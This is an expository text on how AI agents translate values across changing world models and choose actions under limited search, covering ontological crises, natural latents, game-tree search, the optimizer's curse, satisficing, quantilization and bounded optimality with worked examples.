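A model's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms, it no longer has a clear way to score a state.

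De Blanc gives a method for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one when both have finitely many states. At each step, the model receives one of the agent's actions, moves to a new hidden state and produces an observation. The matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and the matrix A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. De Blanc assumes that the actions and observations are the same in both models.

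The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

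Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows his description in words.)

He tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs was:

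| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

The new right end gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0, as it should. If the old squares instead had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method also can't distinguish states that behave identically. Suppose the old model contains a safe that nobody can open, with either a diamond or a piece of glass inside, and the agent wants it to be the diamond. Swapping the two states in the translation changes no prediction about actions or observations, so the formula gives the swapped translation the same score as the correct one, even though the swap would reverse the agent's goal.

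### Values about hidden variables

Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values raise the same problem. He models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most variables in the model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are hidden, so the person has to infer them from light and sound. The utility function depends mainly on these hidden variables.

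People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. But "happiness" is a variable in a person's model of the world, and such variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to really be happy, and it is unclear what would satisfy this wish if there are no ghosts.

Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. A person can plan without solving it, because their predictions and utilities use the same variables. The problem arises when there is a second model, such as that of an AI system trying to help the person. The system's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but the utility function's inputs may not exist in its own.

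A commenter on the post objects to looking for a general answer from outside. People often find that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to adjust. The commenter thinks an AI system should learn which ways of adjusting people would endorse. This seems right for ghosts, where finding a match is not enough, but the system still has to identify those views in its own model of the person.

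Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some hidden variables can always be translated between models. Suppose Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities for two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between them, so once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be certain Bob's hidden variable determines hers, whichever such model he uses, exactly when X₁ alone determines her variable and X₂ alone does too. They call such a variable a *natural latent*.

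This is enough because each value of Bob's variable fixes the value of Alice's. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Alice's variable calculated from X₁ is independent of the one calculated from X₂. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases.

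Temperature comes close to meeting this condition. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any moderately large region gives the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are nearly independent. De Blanc's agent can use this to solve its problem. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two regions of the gas and explains why they agree, the model contains enough information to calculate the temperature, whether or not it mentions atoms.

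The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met, but natural latents don't always exist. The contents of the sealed safe aren't a natural latent, for example, because no observation determines them. The two models must also make the same predictions about the relevant observations, and people often adopt a better model because it predicts something different. Finally, the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it.

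Some recent systems write their goals in terms of objects they have inferred. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive test environments. At the start, the agent knows which actions are available but not what they do or what earns reward. It infers objects with types, properties and relations, and writes Python programs to predict how they change and which states bring reward. It plans by running these programs forward, and keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language. If it revises its objects, it can test a new reward program against the rewards it receives. An agent with a hand-written utility function can't test a new version this way, because no later observation shows how the designer would have written the function in terms of the new objects.

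### States that the model merges

*Values* describes a typical world model as an enormously reduced version of the world, which probably loses information. Suppose the model m gives two different states of the world, w₁ and w₂, the same description. Then

U(m(w₁)) = U(m(w₂))

for every utility function U, just as any function of the courier's final location gave the same score to arriving with the parcel and arriving without it.

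Suppose the river robot's model has only one final state for the bridge, "across by bridge", which covers both the good crossing worth 12 and the bad one worth 3. The designer has to give this state a single number. The average, 7.5, leads to the right choice at first, since the ferry is worth 8 and the highway 8.8. If someone repairs the bridge and the chance of a good crossing rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 3 = 11.1, and the robot should take the side road. But it still scores the bridge at 7.5, so it takes the highway.

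The robot also sees no benefit in anything that only improves its chances within the merged state. If it could guarantee a good crossing by giving up 1 point, the bridge would be worth 11, but in the robot's model this would only lower the bridge's score from 7.5 to 6.5. Information distinguishing the states that were merged has no value to it either, so it would give up nothing for the sign at the fork that made the side road worth 10 to the original robot.

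Merging is harmless if the merged states have the same utility and every action has the same results in each of them. The river robot can safely ignore the colours of the other cars. But a model built only to predict observations may merge states that produce the same observations even when people care about the difference. Wentworth's example is caring about the happiness of someone you will never meet. If nothing you do affects that person, an observer also can't tell from your choices that you care.

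Merging can also happen when an AI system asks people what they want. In another of Wentworth's examples, a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that hardly any of the pictures show, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without a genocide. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where the news shows mass graves. The system may conclude that the person prefers killings to go unreported.

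A merged score can persist after the agent's model becomes more detailed. If the river robot later learns to distinguish good crossings from bad ones, a map like de Blanc's will translate both back to "across by bridge" and give each a utility of 7.5. The robot can then predict the difference but is still indifferent to it, and somebody has to supply the missing preference. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, treats changes in a model's level of detail as one broad category of the problem and argues that different categories need different methods. The robot's case supports this, because no translation can recover a preference that the old utility function doesn't contain.

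## How does an agent choose when it cannot search to the end?

Backward induction starts from the ends of the game tree, and in chess no machine can reach them all. A player usually has about 30 legal moves. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves on each side has about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

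### Stopping early

Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead, estimating the value of each position there, and carrying the estimates back to the current position as if they were final utilities. His example formula adds up the values of White's pieces and subtracts those of Black's. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Smaller terms cover weak pawns and the number of available moves. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so no other advantage can outweigh checkmate.

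Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black's best replies leave White with estimates of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first move. This is the minimax rule from the river robot's tree, applied to estimates of the positions where the search stops instead of the utilities of final states.

At the river, a robot that looks only one step ahead needs estimates for the clear highway, the jam and the fork. If it estimates the highway correctly but gives the fork 9 instead of 8, it compares 8.8 for the highway with 9 for the fork and takes the wrong road, which lowers its expected utility by 0.8.

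If every estimate the agent uses where its search stops is within e of the true value, the action it chooses is worth at most 2e less than the best one. Taking averages and maxima never increases the largest error, so the value the agent computes for each action is also within e of the true value. The chosen action can therefore be overrated by at most e, and the best one underrated by at most e. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a search that stops ten steps ahead, the limit on the loss falls to about 0.7e.

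Shannon warned that his formula works only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead for one move. He therefore wanted the program to follow captures and other forced sequences until the position was quiet.

Slower threats cause a related mistake, which the chess programmer Hans Berliner named the *horizon effect*. Suppose a program is bound to lose a bishop, worth 3, within the moves it examines. Giving away a pawn would delay that loss until just after those moves. That line scores −1 instead of −3, so the program gives away the pawn and then loses the bishop too.

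### When deeper search decides worse

Looking further ahead would have saved the pawn, but it doesn't always help. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau described game trees in which deeper search leads to worse decisions.

In a small tree of this kind, every position offers two moves, and each position at the cut is a win for the player to move with probability 0.618, independently of the others. This number keeps the proportion of wins the same at every depth, because a player is lost only if both moves lead to wins for the opponent, and 0.618² ≈ 1 − 0.618. The program's estimate is wrong about one position in ten, and the program tosses a coin when its two moves look equally good. Suppose that one of those moves wins and the other loses.

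| Moves looked ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the losing move | 10% | 13% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

The program classifies a lost position correctly only if it classifies both replies correctly. With a 10% error rate where the search stops, it therefore misclassifies 19% of lost positions one level up. Errors about won positions partly cancel, but not enough to make up for this.

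Chess programs do play better when they search deeper, and the assumption of independence explains much of the difference. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves, so neighbouring positions usually have similar values. Nau found that the problem disappeared in games with this property. Some lines also end in checkmate before the search is cut off, which gives the program a few exact values among its estimates.

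### Estimates from simulated play

Programmers never found a formula for evaluating Go positions that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess. From 2006, many turned to *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates a position's value by playing on from it many times.

Each round begins at the current position and follows the tree built so far. On reaching a situation that isn't in the tree, the program adds it, and then plays quickly to the end, perhaps at random. It adds the result to the running average of every action along the path. To decide which action to follow within the tree, a common version uses

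average result + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of rounds that have reached this situation, n is the number that took the action, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for actions it has seldom tried.

If the river robot picked its later steps only at random, the highway would average 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 and the side road 7.75, so it would wrongly take the side road. The formula corrects this over time. Suppose seven rounds by the side road have averaged 7.71, three by the highway 7.33, and c is 2. The side road scores 8.86 and the highway 9.09, so the program tries the highway next. As rounds accumulate there, the program more often goes direct when the road is clear and turns back in a jam. The highway's average then rises towards 8.8 and the side road's towards 8.

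DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) replaced the random play with a neural network. Given a position, the network estimates the result of the game and assigns each move a probability, which guides where the search looks first. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network's estimates towards the actual results of the games, and its move probabilities towards how often the search had tried each move. The estimates that the search carries back from the positions where it stops therefore still derive from wins, draws and losses.

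AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, while MuZero (2019) had to learn a model of what follows each move. The model turns a hidden description and an action into a new hidden description, rather than predicting the next board. It is trained only to make the rewards, values and moves predicted from these descriptions accurate. It can therefore drop any detail that doesn't affect those predictions, which is efficient but makes the model hard to reuse if the goal later changes.

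### Planning with learned models

Recent agents apply the same scheme to websites, where nobody can write down the rules. In *SIMURA*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025) built a web-browsing agent from language models. One part summarises the current page in words. Another proposes a few actions, a world model predicts what each would lead to, and a critic estimates how close that is to the user's goal. The agent then carries out the first step of the best sequence. A proposed action can be as broad as "explore the website", which shortens the chain of predictions and leaves fewer chances for errors to build up.

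The test set included questions about flights with varying numbers of conditions on dates, transfers and prices. The agent answered 32.2% of the flight questions, while a popular open-source agent answered none. The two agents differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. A better comparison is with the matched baseline, which reasons step by step without simulating outcomes. The planning agent completed up to 124% more tasks than that baseline. Deng and colleagues ran all their experiments in 2024 and note that newer reasoning models may already do some planning internally.

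Simulation can also hurt an agent's performance. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports that several world models lowered success on text-based tasks because the agent acted on bad forecasts. In one setting on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent succeeded 26.1% of the time without forecasts and 24.6% with them. When the system withheld low-confidence forecasts, success rose to 27.6%. On ALFWorld's usual test set of 134 tasks, these percentages correspond to 35, 33 and 37 successes, so the differences could easily be luck. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) tested Monte Carlo tree search on the same game and found that search alone was not enough. The paper's own agent learns from its world model and varies how far it looks ahead.

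Many planners that work from images draw random sequences of movements, predict the result of each, score how close it is to the goal, and draw new sequences near the best ones. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines whether failures occur because the search doesn't find good sequences or because the scoring ranks them too low. In one comparison, the planner had 30 candidate sequences and chose among them by either the model's predictions or their real results, using the same measure of distance to the goal. With real results, it solved 52 tasks that it had failed with predictions, and failed 2 that it had solved with predictions. With a second model, the counts were 49 and 1. In the tasks solved only with real results, a better sequence was already among the candidates, but the model's predictions caused the planner to rank it too low.

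*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared the top-scored action sequence with a random one from the final candidates. The top-scored sequence did far better after a small search, but the two succeeded about equally often after the wide search that the released systems use. The wide search helped mainly by producing a good set of candidates. Replanning after every few movements also raised success, though it isn't always the best use of computing time. In the Push-T task, one large search succeeded in 70 of 144 attempts, compared with 52 when the planner spread the same amount of search over several rounds.

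Changing the planner's target can help more than searching more. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), two rounds of search towards a nearby target beat thirty rounds towards the final goal on all four tasks. Like Shannon's formula, the nearby target gives the planner something useful to measure at a point it can predict.

Even a model that fits all its data can produce plans that fail. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns the conditions and effects of actions from images. In a simulated table-setting task, its model matched every observed transition, yet longer plans succeeded less often than shorter ones. A planner combines actions in ways the data may never have covered.

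### The winner's score is too high

An agent that picks the action with the highest noisy estimate tends to overestimate that action's value, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.56 with two actions and 1.54 with ten. For 100 actions, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an average gap of 5.015 between the highest and lowest estimates. Because the errors are symmetric around 0, the highest estimate averages half of that, about 2.51.

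James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any true values. Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the one that is really best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_j − μ_j

because V_i is at least V_j and μ_i is at most μ_j. The right side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased, so the left side averages zero or more.

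The effect shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this were wrong because of an error in their simulation, and a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives larger disappointments. These are some of the corrected figures for three options with equally spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
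|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the river robot's estimates of its two roads had errors of this size, it would take the side road 29% of the time. On average it would expect 9.05 and get 8.57.

Shared errors do less harm than independent ones. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks it. If both estimates depend on the same mistaken assumption, both are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's score is right on average.

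Planning makes the problem worse, because the agent picks the highest estimate at every choice in the tree. With two actions at each of ten steps and no chance events, it picks the highest of 1,024 estimates. If all of those final states are actually worth 0, the chosen plan's estimate is still about 3.2 on average.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior expectation. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

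m + w · (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = σ, the agent moves each estimate halfway back to m. If the agent knows that every option is worth 0, then τ is 0 and every corrected estimate is 0, which is correct.

This removes the disappointment because each corrected estimate is the average true value given everything the agent has observed, including all the original estimates. Those estimates already determine which option ranks highest, so choosing that option adds no bias.

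If all options have the same prior and the same size of error, the correction does not change their order, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label, 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. An agent that chooses the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins instead of the 50 it could have had.

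We can find the right choice without knowing this. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, so the real contents seem to account for a variance of only 5, which makes w about 0.07. The nine labels average 48.6, so the corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4, which makes the exact 50 the better choice.

Here we knew the size of the errors from the dice. Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get these error distributions in general. A planner that has often compared its predictions with results can estimate them, but one considering an unfamiliar kind of action has little evidence for doing so. It may then put the most trust in its most extreme estimates, which tend to contain the largest errors.

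### Pollock's objection to ranking plans

So far the agent has compared options of the same kind. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that real plans often can't be ranked by expected value, because they cover different amounts of the agent's life.

His example is an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 6 and delivering it to office 2 is worth 5, so the first plan looks better. But the robot could deliver to office 2 and then recharge its battery, which is worth another 3, for a total of 8. This longer plan still competes with delivering to office 1, because the document needs to go to only one office. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still, at 9, but someone can always extend the losing plan again. If the robot can adopt a plan only when no competitor scores higher, it may never adopt one.

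Ruling out combined plans wouldn't help, because the agent could miss the best choice. Suppose a truck has to carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once risks damaging the springs, but it may still score higher than carrying only one of them. The best choice is two separate trips, which the agent finds only by considering the trips together.

A plan for the agent's entire life would avoid the problem, since nobody can extend it, but Pollock argues that such plans are too large to construct. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of the world can face 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different situations.

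He proposes *locally global planning* instead. The agent keeps a *master plan*, M, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It then looks for changes, each of which may add some smaller plans and delete others. It makes a change C exactly when

EV(M with change C) > EV(M)

For example, a robot truck that discovers a cheaper petrol station replaces its plan to visit the old one with a plan to visit the new one. The agent acts on the best master plan it has at the time, since there is no final, optimal one to find.

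A defender of expected utility can reply that the office robot's problem comes from scoring one plan to a later point than the other. If the robot adds the value of the state each delivery leaves it in, both totals include the chance to recharge. The totals are then 9 and 8, in favor of office 1. Shannon's estimates serve the same purpose in chess, where some lines stop sooner than others. Pollock's rule also compares expected values, but those of whole master plans.

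That seems a good answer to the claim that the comparison makes no sense, but the practical difficulty remains because the robot still needs an estimate of everything it might do later. Pollock's method avoids this by considering one change at a time, but it can get stuck. For example, if the plan is for a truck to carry the gold and silver together, the method will never switch to two trips unless it happens to consider deleting that plan and adding two others in a single change.

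A problem can also be easier than its size suggests. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and each block removed pays $100. On average, half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button and can pay $1 to look at the table in between. There are more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible beliefs, but everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. Each push has an expected value of 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53, and people can see this without considering the states that other plans would lead to.

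### Stopping when the result is good enough

One alternative is Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it instead of searching for the best one. The agent then stays with that option, whereas Pollock's planner will drop a good plan if it discovers a better one.

A satisficer can set its aspiration level by comparing the expected gain from examining another option with the utility lost by examining it. Suppose each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and examining one reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. If the agent already has an option worth 8, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, and would then be better by 1 point on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.2, which equals the loss. The agent should stop at the first option worth 8 or more, so in this case satisficing maximises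 expected utility once the loss from searching is included.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that expected utility should account for what the agent loses by deliberating. The river robot gets 8.57 on average with noisy estimates and would get 8.8 with exact calculation, so it should calculate exactly only if doing so lowers its utility by less than 0.23. But it can't know this figure without already knowing much about the tree. Russell and Subramanian point out that working out which calculations to do also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. In practice, programmers use simple rules, such as a time limit for each chess move.

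*Quantilization*, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, also limits how hard the agent optimises, but does so to limit the harm from errors in its utility estimates. The agent starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what a person might do in the same situation. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the average harm can't exceed 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, however wrong the estimates are.

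Suppose one ordinary action in a million is a disaster that the agent mistakenly scores highest. A maximiser always picks it, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it once in 10,000 choices. The same limit means a quantilizer will rarely pick an excellent action that people hardly ever take. The guarantee also offers little protection if the ordinary behaviour was already dangerous. Quantilization doesn't correct the estimates either. If every action is really worth 0, the top tenth still score about 1.75 on average.

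### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian keep the maximisation but apply it to programs. They distinguish a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action at once, from a *calculatively rational* one, which eventually computes what would have been the best action when it started. A chess program of the second kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

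l\* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

Here L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the utility of the history that results when M runs program l in environment E. V automatically accounts for the time a program spends computing, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime. The definition makes L_M finite, so a best program always exists.

The best program may do no planning. Suppose the river robot needs ten seconds to work through its tree, and each second of delay loses it 0.1 points. It then gets 8.8 − 1 = 7.8. Another program could skip the search and always take the highway, going direct if the road is clear and turning back if it is jammed. It would get the full 8.8.

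Now suppose that on half the days, the chance of a clear highway is only 0.3, and the robot knows each morning what the chance is. On those days the highway is worth 5.8, so the fixed program averages 7.3 over all days. The planning program takes the side road on those days and averages 8.4 − 1 = 7.4 overall, slightly better than the fixed program. If thinking took twelve seconds, the fixed program would be better again.

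The designer still has to find the best program, and that search can be harder than any single decision the program will make. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when given a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program on hard enough problems. The designer also needs to know what environments the agent will face. But the designer can work in advance and spend a month on a question that the robot would have to answer in a second.
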